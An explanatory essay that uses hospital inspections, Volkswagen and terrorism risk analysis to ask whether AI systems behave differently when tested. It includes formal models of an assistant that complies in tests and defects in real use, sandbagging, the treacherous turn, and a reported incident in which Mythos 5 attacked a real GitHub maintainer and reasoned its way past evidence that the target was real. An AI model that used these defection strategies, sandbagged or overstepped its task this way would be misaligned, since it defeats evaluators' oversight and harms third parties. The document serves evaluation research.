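Behaviour can change under observation even when nobody is trying to mislead. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects each one without warning every 18 to 36 months. The inspectors stay for about a week, during which the staff know they are there.

In a 2017 paper, Michael Barnett and colleagues compared death rates for patients admitted to hospital during inspection weeks with rates for those admitted in the three weeks before and after. They used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans, for 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. Of the 244,787 patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the 1,462,339 admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% interval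 0.01 to 0.22). In major teaching hospitals, it was 0.38 points (0.03 to 0.74).

One strength of the design is that the visits were unannounced, so patients could not have chosen their week of admission around them. The two groups were also similar in age, illness and treatment. The researchers randomly shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, and the fall in deaths was larger with the real dates than with 99.5% of the shuffled ones.

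The result is much less clear than Volkswagen's. Both intervals come close to zero, and the researchers found no significant change in the more specific outcomes they examined, such as *Clostridium difficile* infections and deaths after cardiac arrest in hospital, so if inspections save lives, they must do so in some other way. According to Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, the researchers said that identifying the changes in behaviour would take further work, and one of them suggested that staff might be more focused and less often interrupted. A commentator in The Rheumatologist asked whether hospitals had made a concerted effort to follow safe practices or "something else" was going on.

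Data from inspection weeks alone would give an estimated death rate of 7.03%, and adding more inspection weeks would not bring the estimate closer to the 7.21% rate in the surrounding weeks. This error is too small to matter for many purposes, but it could matter to patients. If the adjusted difference is real and inspections caused it, the same care in the surrounding weeks would have prevented about 1,750 deaths, though the interval runs from roughly 150 to 3,200. We know the size of the error only because Medicare records deaths whether or not inspectors are present. From the inspection results alone, we could not have told a gap of this size from one like Volkswagen's.

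### Who did the deceiving

A natural objection is that people were responsible for all of this. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software, and the polluters and officials who responded to the EPA's calendar could read it. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that in most known cases of technology undermining an evaluation, the impulse to deceive came from humans. Their examples include smartphones whose software boosts performance during common benchmarks, and HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a firmware update. The programmers had delayed the change by several months, which made it harder to detect.

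Test statistics can mislead even if nobody designed the system to deceive. A Volkswagen's laboratory emissions results would have been just as misleading if its software had acquired its separate test and road modes by accident.

The objection does succeed on how likely such behaviour is in an AI system. Volkswagen's supervisors had a commercial motive, and its engineers knew the test in advance and chose what the software would do. Their case shows that a machine can pass official tests for years while failing in ordinary use, but not that training would produce the same behaviour in an AI system without anyone intending it, or how often that would happen.

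Ofria's digital organisms are one of a few examples of deception that nobody designed. Kovařík and colleagues also cite a simulated robotic hand that researchers trained to grasp an object, using human judgements of its performance. The hand learned to look as though it was grasping the object. This is good evidence that training can reward the appearance of success, but the hand is a weaker parallel to Volkswagen than the organisms are, because it took advantage of what the evaluators could not see and did not need to recognise when they were watching.

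The Volkswagen case was also easier to resolve because people were involved. An employee eventually told regulators about the two modes. About 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, but the company later recovered many of them. If an AI system learned to behave differently when tested without its developers' knowledge, no employee could confess and there would be no emails describing the plan.

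## How a system that chooses when to fail responds to testing

Volkswagen's engineers and the polluters in Zou's study adapted to how inspectors measured them. Analysts of terrorism face a similar difficulty, because an attacker may study the defences, and even the official risk estimates, before deciding what to do. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, analysts argued for years over whether an attacker's choices can have a probability the way a pump's failures do.

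### Probabilities for an adversary who reacts

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of biological attacks with an event tree, which splits an attack into steps and assigns a probability to each possible outcome of each step. The method, called probabilistic risk assessment, comes from studies of nuclear accidents and other failures of engineered systems. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (National Research Council, 2008) objected that the department had treated terrorists' decisions as random events. In the department's model, the chance that terrorists would choose an attack did not depend on how much damage it would do.

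The Council wanted the department to add models in which terrorists make choices. In one of these, the government first buys defences, such as vaccines. The attacker sees them and picks the most damaging attack still available, and the government then limits the damage with whatever it has in stock. The model is deliberately pessimistic, since an attacker with some other aim would do less harm than it predicts.

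Ezell and colleagues (2010) defended the older method in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, whether it concerns terrorists, storms or machines. They recommended multiplying estimates of the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, and the harm it would then do.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives examples in which an estimate changes the thing it estimates. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns the ranking might avoid the top two because he expects strong defences there, avoid the bottom two because they would probably fail, and carry out the third. The two attacks ranked most likely then have no chance of happening. Another attacker, unsure what would work,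 might carry out whichever attack the experts thought most likely to succeed, so a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

Past frequencies can mislead too. Brown and Cox give these invented figures for the success of two kinds of attack:

| Attackers | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

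Both groups do about twice as well with B as with A, and A looks more dangerous only because elite attackers have mostly used it. A defender who sees only the bottom row will strengthen the defences against A, which seems four times as likely to succeed. If the new defences push attackers towards B, each group's success rate will roughly double. The defender's figures were accurate, but they reflected the attacks chosen under the old defences.

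The best defence may also depend on what the attacker can find out. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has 60%, and either would kill a million people. The defender can prevent 90% of the deaths from one attack by concentrating on it, or 80% of the deaths from either by dividing the budget. If the attacker has to choose without learning more, he will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, he will switch to A when it would not. Concentrating on B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while dividing the budget saves 576,000.

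An attacker's success rate also depends on patience. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits for a day when the chance of success is high enough. If each day's chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, an attacker who waits for at least 50% will strike after two days on average and succeed 75% of the time. One who waits for at least 95% will strike after 20 days on average and succeed 97.5% of the time. The defences are the same in both cases, so nobody could calculate either success rate from the defences alone.

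Ezell replied that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have. This is true, but it doesn't rule out all use of probabilities. Brown and Cox use many in their own examples, and they accept that an analyst can model what an attacker might learn. Part of the disagreement is about terminology. *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk* defends the method in a broad sense that includes decision trees, one of the tools the Council recommended.

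*A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (2011) describes a choice between modelling terrorists' decisions as uncertainties for the defender and modelling them as decisions the attacker makes. The two approaches can agree if the defender's uncertainty covers how the attacker reasons. It seems indefensible to use a single attack probability that stays fixed while the defences change. Evaluators of an AI system that reacts to testing make the same mistake if they assume it would fail equally often however many tests it had to pass.

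### A coding assistant and 1,000 tests

Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which an AI coding assistant may be an adversary. A company plans to give the assistant 1,000 test tasks and, if the company finds nothing wrong, release it for 10,000 real ones. On each task, the assistant either complies by writing secure code or defects by writing code with a security hole. Before the tests, the company thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned, meaning that it always complies, or misaligned, meaning that it prefers to defect in real use.

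In the naive analysis, a misaligned assistant defects at a fixed rate, such as 1% per task. Its chance of passing all 1,000 test tasks is then 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, so a clean record reduces the odds of misalignment from even to below 1 in 20,000. The same arithmetic nearly ruled out the faulty system in the earlier example with three explanations. If a misaligned assistant did pass, it would write about 100 insecure programs.

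Now suppose the assistant recognises every test, perhaps because the company uses a well-known benchmark. A misaligned assistant writes secure programs in all 1,000 tests and then insecure ones in all 10,000 real uses. An aligned assistant and a misaligned one were both certain to pass, so the odds that the assistant is misaligned are still even, and the company should expect 5,000 insecure programs on average. The tests still show the minimum the assistant can do, because it cannot fake an ability it lacks.

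### Tests that look exactly like real use

The company is best placed when the assistant cannot tell tests from real tasks and cannot remember earlier ones. The assistant must then defect with the same probability, p, on every test and every real task. Which p would serve a misaligned assistant best?

Give a value of 0 to not being released and 1 to each defection in real use, and let u be the value of each compliant act in real use. These numbers only describe which outcomes the assistant's behaviour favours. With N tests and M real tasks, the assistant's expected value is its chance of passing multiplied by what it gains if released:

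(1 − p)^N × M × [p + (1 − p)u]

The number of real tasks multiplies the whole expression, so it has no effect on the best p. If q = 1 − p is the chance of complying, the rest of the expression becomes

q^N − (1 − u)q^(N+1)

This is largest where its slope is zero, which requires N = (N + 1)(1 − u)q. The best defection probability is therefore

p = 1 − N / ((N + 1)(1 − u))

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

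Suppose compliance is worth nothing to the assistant, so u = 0. With 1,000 tests, p is 1 in 1,001. The assistant has a 37% chance of passing, and if released it will write about 10 insecure programs. After a clean record, the company should put the probability of misalignment at 27%, whereas the naive analysis gave a probability below 1 in 20,000.

Further tests would not reduce that 27%. If the company ran 10,000 tests, the assistant's best policy would be to defect about once in 10,000 tasks, and it would still pass 37% of the time. However, the extra tests would lead it to write about one insecure program instead of ten.

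The result changes sharply if compliance has even a small value or cost. In this table, each cell gives the chance of passing, followed by the expected number of insecure programs if the company releases the assistant:

| Tests | u = +0.001 | u = 0 | u = −0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41%; 89 | 37%; 99 | 33%; 109 |
| 1,000 | 100%; 0 | 37%; 10 | 13.5%; 20 |
| 10,000 | 100%; 0 | 37%; 1 | 1 in 60,000; 11 |

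In the first column, each honest task is worth a thousandth of a defection to the assistant. That is enough to make it behave perfectly once there are at least 999 tests, because a defection would put too many honest tasks at risk. Adding more tests changes nothing, since the assistant has already stopped defecting. In the last column, the assistant would rather not be released than do only honest work. It therefore takes more risks, and a long series of tests almost always catches it.

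Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen prove a more general version of this in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (2024). With enough tests, a developer can either screen out a misaligned AI or discipline its behaviour as thoroughly as the developer likes. But a company that sees only a clean record cannot tell whether its assistant is aligned or only disciplined, and a disciplined assistant may stop complying if it becomes able to recognise real use.

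The formula also gives the naive defection rate of 1% when u is about −0.009, so the naive analysis is right about an assistant that loses nearly a hundredth as much from each honest task as it gains from a defection. A company would need to know u to within about a thousandth to choose between these conclusions, and nobody can measure an AI system's preferences that precisely.

### When more tests add nothing

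Most real evaluations probably fall between full recognition and none. Kovařík and colleagues therefore consider a version, taken from Chen and colleagues, in which each task contains either unmistakable evidence of whether it is a test or no evidence at all. A misaligned assistant complies when it knows the task is a test and defects when it knows the task is real. When there is no evidence, its behavior depends on whether evidence tends to appear in tests or in real tasks.

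Suppose that tests never give themselves away but a share d of real tasks do. If x is the chance of defecting without evidence, and compliance is again worth nothing, the assistant's expected value per real task is

(1 − x)^N × [d + (1 − d)x]

The best x is zero whenever d is at least 1/(N + 1). With 1,000 tests, this condition is met if the assistant can recognise 1 real task in 1,000 as real. It can then comply whenever it is unsure and defect only when it is certain. It will still write about 10 insecure programs, as it did when it could not recognise any real tasks, but its chance of passing rises from 37% to 100%. If it can recognise 1% of real tasks, it will write about 100. The company could run a million tests without catching it or changing its behaviour.

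Extra tests can even make detection less likely. Suppose that the assistant can recognize 1 real task in 2,000 as real. With 1,000 tests, it still sometimes writes an insecure program when it is unsure whether a task is real, and the company catches it 39% of the time. With 2,000 tests, that risk is no longer worth taking, so the company never catches it. The extra tests reduce the expected number of insecure programs from ten to five, but the company would have no way of knowing that those programs existed.

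If evidence that appears only in tests lets the assistant recognise 90% of them, only about 100 of the 1,000 could catch it, and they restrain it no more than 100 perfect tests would. It passes 37% of the time and then writes about 100 insecure programs. If it recognises more than 99.9% of the tests, it will defect whenever it sees no evidence of a test. In this case more tests can help, because they add to the few it fails to recognise.

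Developers who want realistic tests look for artificial details to remove, but these calculations suggest they should look just as hard for details that occur only in real use, such as the unforgeable password in Srivastava's third theorem. Chen and colleagues find that tests can still screen out a misaligned system that has partial evidence about its situation. In this example, tests would only do so if details found only in real use were rarer than about one in N tasks, or if the assistant lost so much by working honestly that waiting for them was not worthwhile.

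### Harm that passes for honest work

So far, the company has recognised every defection. Kovařík and colleagues add a third option, in which the assistant does harm that the company cannot distinguish from compliance. A misaligned assistant gains less from this than from open defection but more than from real compliance, so it never really complies.

The earlier formula still applies if u now stands for the value of hidden harm. With 1,000 indistinguishable tests, the assistant will rely entirely on hidden harm if it is worth at least a thousandth of an open defection. It then passes every test and does some hidden harm in all 10,000 real tasks. If the hidden harm in each task is worth a tenth of an open defection, the total is worth as much to the assistant as 1,000 open defections. Adding tests makes open defection riskier, which makes hidden harm relatively more attractive.

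An aligned assistant may also write insecure code by accident. If it does so once in 1,000 tasks, it has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, the same as the misaligned assistant that values compliance at zero. Passing then doesn't change the odds of misalignment. To learn more, the company would have to examine the insecure programs themselves, because counting them would not distinguish the two assistants.

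Kovařík and colleagues present all of these models as illustrations and warn against applying a result where its assumptions do not hold. For example, in the model where tests are indistinguishable from real tasks, a large enough test set can make the harm from misaligned AI as small as the tester likes. This result fails if even a little harm is hidden or the AI can recognise a few real tasks.

### Waiting for a larger opportunity

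Every task in the coding example is equally important, but the stakes in real work vary, and a system that chooses when to fail can wait for a task that matters. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. Because only actions can demonstrate reliability, even a person with hostile motives gains by giving accurate information or doing useful work for a while. The theory also describes when that person benefits from exploiting the resulting reputation.

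Take a dishonest bookkeeper who handles one account a day. He could steal $1,000 from most accounts, but 1 account in 100 would let him steal $100,000. Any theft ends his job. If c is the chance that the job would otherwise last until the next day, then passing up a small theft to wait for a large one is worth, in thousands of dollars,

c / (1 − 0.99c)

Waiting is worth more than the $1,000 he could take today once c is above about 50%, so he does not need to be very patient. If c is 99%, waiting is worth almost $50,000. An auditor who checks only small accounts will never find a theft, however many they check.

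The auditor could correct this by including large accounts, because they are a normal part of the job and don't signal an inspection. This is harder with AI systems, which may treat a high-stakes task as a sign that they are being evaluated.

Some deceivers can rebuild trust after losing it. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) analyses a sender who reports on quality and follows a rule with two thresholds. The sender reports low quality truthfully until trust reaches the upper threshold, then describes low quality as high until trust falls below the lower one, and then starts again. The lies therefore come in runs that begin when trust is highest. An engineer who started counting failures after one of these runs would see none for a long time and might conclude that a repair had worked.

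In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies similar reasoning to AI. He imagines decades in which better AI causes fewer accidents, as smarter cars crash less and smarter military robots kill fewer bystanders. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a much more capable system and test it in isolation. It behaves increasingly well as they improve it, so they release it. The system cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own aims once it is strong enough, a change Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

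The coding model can reproduce a mild version of this. Under 1,000 indistinguishable tests, an assistant with u = +0.001 never defects. Suppose it then becomes able to gain ten times as much from each defection, while honest work is worth the same to it as before. Relative to the gain from a defection, u has fallen to 0.0001, and the assistant's best policy is now to defect about once in 1,100 tasks. Its aims have not changed, and the record of its earlier good behaviour was accurate.

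The turn does not have to involve a long-term plan. In one of Bostrom's variants, an AI aims to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and making money, and it becomes more useful as it improves. Eventually it works out that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more effective. The AI's early record contains no deception, but it dates from when the AI had fewer options. *Treacherous Turn*, an Alignment Forum page, similarly suggests that an agent may cooperate at first because trade serves it better than force, and stop when it can take what it wants.

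These variants call for different responses. Developers could in principle catch the electrode plan by retesting the system after every gain in ability, much as Waymo assesses each new software version, provided the system does not hide what it has worked out. Bostrom also describes an AI that expects its developers to replace it with another that has similar goals. It might malfunction on purpose in a reassuring way, so that the developers think they have learned something and trust its successor more. Even a failure that developers record and investigate could then mislead them.

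This is a thought experiment, and Bostrom does not estimate how often such a turn would happen. A planned turn would also be hard for a system that is still weak, since it must conceal its aims before it has become good at concealment, and a single slip could reveal them. His argument does show that a trend towards fewer accidents cannot rule out a turn, because the same trend would appear before one.

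### Telling deliberate underperformance from incompetence

A system may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. It may have reason to do this when an evaluation measures dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, because developers may retrain or withhold a system that does too well. A low score could therefore indicate either sandbagging or a real lack of ability.

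*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia et al., 2025) studied how to tell the two apart in a simulation. An agent takes 50 tests and chooses one of five actions in each. The most dangerous action scores 78.4 points on average, and the least dangerous scores 2.4. The agent prefers high scores, but the evaluators shut it down if its total reaches a safety threshold. Otherwise, it may do as it likes for a further period.

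The researchers calculated that the agent's best strategy was to sandbag. With a lenient threshold of 1,000 points, it typically took the most dangerous action for the first five to ten tests and then mixed in safer ones. With a threshold of 200, it switched to the safest action sooner and used it more. Caution was also more worthwhile when the agent would have a longer period of freedom after testing.

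Dyer and colleagues built a statistical test that uses only the scores. It compares the probability that an incompetent agent, which always takes the safest action, would produce the observed scores with the probability that an agent following the best sandbagging strategy would produce them. If the first probability is large enough relative to the second, the test classifies the agent as incompetent. For any given chance of wrongly classifying a sandbagger as incompetent, no other test would correctly identify more incompetent agents.

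The test was run on 10,000 simulated records of each kind. With a threshold of 500 points, it told them apart almost perfectly, even when the agent expected an implausibly long period of freedom. With a threshold of 100, which allows only one extremely dangerous answer, the test became almost useless once the agent expected even a fairly short period of freedom. The strict threshold forces a capable agent to behave almost exactly like an incompetent one, which removes the evidence the test relies on. A harmless, incompetent agent would often cross the strict threshold too, because always taking the safest action would bring an average of 120 points over 50 tests.

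Dyer and colleagues suggest concealing how strict the evaluation is, or how much freedom will follow it. An agent that believes the threshold is lenient will reveal more of its ability. The test works only because the researchers know exactly how their sandbagger behaves. They acknowledge that an advanced agent might anticipate the test and sandbag in some other way, which would make their estimate self-defeating in Brown and Cox's sense. Real incompetence also takes more forms than always choosing the safest action. A model that is good at some dangerous tasks and bad at others would fit neither explanation well.

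### Stable aims, patience and planning

Most of these models assume that the system has stable aims, cares about what happens later and can plan. An AI system may lack any of these, in which case ordinary testing would usually work better.

Training can easily produce unwanted aims. Kovařík and colleagues mention a typing error that reversed a sign in the training of GPT-2, an early language model, and led it to maximise inappropriate content. But the models above also require the same aim to guide the system in every test and every real task. If a misaligned system's aims sometimes shifted at random and it then defected regardless of the risk, long testing would probably expose it, as it would the deceptive system that occasionally slips up. The exception is a system whose aims shift in response to signs that it is being checked, because its tests would show only one set of aims.

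For an AI system that runs as many separate copies, caring about the future means caring about what other copies will bring about. A copy that complies in a test gives up a chance to defect so that other copies can defect in real use. If each copy cared only about the task in front of it, it would have no reason to do this, and the first few tests would catch it. It may be enough for the copies to care about the same results, even if they have no wish to survive. Bostrom points out that an AI might accept being shut down if it expected a successor with the same goals.

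An assistant in the coding model could do nearly as well with a rough estimate of the optimal defection rate. When compliance is worth nothing, an assistant that defected once in 500 tasks, twice as often as it should, would lose only about a quarter of its expected gain. Defecting far too often would be disastrous for it. If it planned for 1,000 tests and the company ran 10,000, its chance of passing would fall from 37% to about 1 in 22,000. A company therefore gains something by keeping the number of tests secret, for the same reason that Dyer and colleagues want to hide the safety threshold.

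Selection can sometimes take the place of planning, as it did with Ofria's digital organisms over many rounds in which his test removed some organisms and the rest reproduced. A developer who repeatedly retrains an AI model until it passes the same tests may create this kind of pressure, but testing a model once before releasing it does not.

A system makes testing least informative by behaving well unless it has clear evidence that a task is real. This strategy also needs the least planning. The system has to recognise that evidence when it appears, but it does not have to estimate how many tests there will be or how likely it is to be caught.

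## Whether current AI systems act differently when they recognise a test

A system that misbehaves only in real use has to recognise when it is being tested, change its behaviour in response, and have some reason to do so. There is strong evidence that current AI models can recognise tests, and good evidence that this sometimes changes their behaviour, for better or worse. There is weak evidence that the change serves a hidden aim.

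### Recognising a test

Researchers can ask a model whether a conversation came from a test, or they can search its output for remarks about being tested. Needham and colleagues asked models directly in an early study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). The best models recognised tests much better than chance, though not as well as people.

In an April 2026 case study, the UK AI Security Institute collected real sessions in which its staff had worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant, then had another AI model act out similar tasks. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* reports that the best of three Claude models picked out the simulated session from a pair only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a good result for the testers, but even if no guesser could do better, failure rates in tests and in real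 use could still differ by up to 24 percentage points, by the 2a − 1 bound, where a is the accuracy.

The models recognised simulations much more easily when the task gave them an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research. They often mentioned the unusually high stakes.

Unprompted remarks are harder to interpret. In the institute's sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it reasoned in writing first. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. Yet when asked directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better at telling some of these scenarios from real work, so a model that mentions tests less often is not necessarily worse at spotting them. OpenAI's GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute could not see its reasoning. Remarks can also overstate how well models recognise tests, since models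 often raised the possibility of a test and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real.

More recent models often mention tests. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more such signs than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the system card, or safety report, that OpenAI published with it in November 2026, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's comparison with real traffic found that such signs are far rarer in ordinary use.

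### Whether recognition changes behaviour

If a model behaves better in the cases where it mentions a test, recognising the test may not be the cause, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also be the ones where misconduct is most obviously wrong.

Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for causal evidence in a 2025 study of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. Models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning treated the situation as a test of their alignment, and more when it did not. This is direct evidence against the assumption that behaviour is independent of observation, at least for those models and tasks. The researchers also trained models not to act covertly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training carried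 over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

The institute's case study looked for sabotage and found none. Each of the four models tested played a research assistant inside an AI company, with tasks such as making another model less inclined to preserve itself. An AI judge flagged a few cases as sabotage, but human reviewers checked some of these and found that none was sabotage. This is some evidence that the models were not inclined to sabotage. The evidence is limited because the Claude models could tell these scenarios from ordinary work, and the institute acknowledges that a model might attempt sabotage only when confident of not being caught.

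The case study also found that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often openly refused to help with safety research they considered inappropriate. Sonnet 4.5 did this twice in real use as well, when the institute's own staff asked for help. In one case, it would not format some text because the text described scenarios from the study. Two cases cannot establish a rate, but they suggest that at least some test behaviour carries over into real work.

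### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine test of hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the AI agents in the test had open internet access and ran with some of their safety filters disabled. One agent was Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to selected organisations. Its task was to retrieve protected information from a simulated computer network.

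When its first attempts failed, Mythos 5 turned to a real software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. The attack failed, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

The maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, but Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute did not know at first how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario. The institute had also not told the agents to stay off the internet, so a simple misunderstanding seemed possible.

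In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation by replaying the task in a simulation, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. In long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 statements to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the attack.

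After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside its task, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 statements, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. If the runs were independent, we can be 95% confident that the rate in this situation is above about 89%. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

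Anthropic's separate analysis, published the same day in October, also pointed to something specific to Mythos 5. Kumari reports that the model started the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the task, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

An evaluator who relied on Mythos 5's answers would have expected it to stop. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. For three of the six, the gap between answers and actions mostly disappeared when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real. This pattern resembles behaving well when someone is checking, but nothing shows that the models recognised the questions as a check. The researchers suggest another explanation, that safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

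Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. It pointed to a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the project, though many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes took the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although Anthropic had deployed it in June of that year. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They call this motivated reasoning, and think the most likely motive was to complete the assigned task.

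Reasoning of this kind can make detection less likely, because a monitor that reads it may accept the excuse. After a separate incident, Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed the misconduct for this reason. But the company said its internal systems would have flagged the July attack immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

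### Why lower attack rates are hard to interpret

Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, several times each. Each exercise named the permitted targets and began with a summary of failed attempts. This table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason its reasoning gave when it did not:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not attacking |
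|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or not permitted |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

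GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made no attacks, but for different reasons. By the rule of three, GPT-5.5's 500 runs would put its attack rate below 0.6% if we treat them as independent, even though it did each exercise five times. But it mostly held back because an attack looked impractical, so the rate could be much higher where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8's measured rate may also be too low, because most of its runs ended early when it ran out of room for text.

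Opus 5.5's reasons for holding back are more reassuring, but Anthropic's newer models also mention much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. In the replays of the July incident, models that suspected such a test generally did not attack. The fall from 60% to 1% or less could therefore mean that Anthropic's training improved, that the newer models are better at spotting tests, or both. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently separate these explanations.

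Test recognition alone could explain Opus 5's 1% attack rate only if it suspected a test in roughly 98% of runs, assuming that it would attack as often as Mythos 5 when it suspected nothing and never when it suspected a test. That seems very high, so better training probably accounts for some of the difference between the two models. But we cannot rule out recognition by counting how often models remark that they are being tested, because they may recognise a test without mentioning it. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time, though the question itself may have prompted some of those answers.

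According to Transformer, Apollo Research concluded that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment, because the model so often showed awareness of being evaluated. The GPT-6.2 Astra system card does not resolve this problem, because that model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests while showing more evaluation awareness.

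### Misconduct in apparent simulations

So far, recognising a test has made models behave better. But a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may behave worse, because it may conclude that nobody can get hurt. A single count of evaluation awareness can combine the suspicion that someone is judging the model's conduct with the suspicion that its targets are not real.

In the clearest example, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly identified the results from its software tools as fabricated in 89% of runs of the institute's exercises. The model still tried to deliver malicious code in about a third of runs. If it would have been more careful with real targets, the exercises overstated its failure rate in real use.

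In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) accept that the model's belief that it was in a simulation may explain some of the attacks, but give reasons to doubt that it explains them all. The model sometimes attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. It also found flaws in the simulation that weren't there. For example, it called a 64-character code fake because it had counted only 63 characters. Like Mythos 5, the model may have been looking for an excuse to attack.

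The instructions also affected how often the model attacked. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had most often produced attacks in early testing and added a line saying that anything not listed as permitted was forbidden. GPT-6 Astra then tried to deliver malicious code in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50. The added line did not make the simulation more realistic, so a belief that nothing was real cannot fully explain the original attacks.

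Models can also mistake real surroundings for a simulation. Anthropic reports that in its own incidents, it had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. OpenAI found signs that models thought they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators count misconduct as important evidence even when the model says nothing is real. This seems right, because a model that attacks whenever it decides its target is simulated will sometimes attack a real one.

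Nobody can safely treat a failure rate measured in a test as either a minimum or a maximum for real use. The measured rate may be too low if the system suspects an alignment test, and too high if it suspects a simulation. An evaluator who sees the system express both suspicions does not know which way to correct the rate.

### Learning to please the grader

Training can unintentionally make a model's behaviour depend on how it expects to be judged. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards. These two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

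Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They wrote two sets of fictional documents, thousands in all, such as news articles and company memos, and trained a copy of the same model on each set. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to its supervisor.

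The models came from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on ability and left out safety training. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

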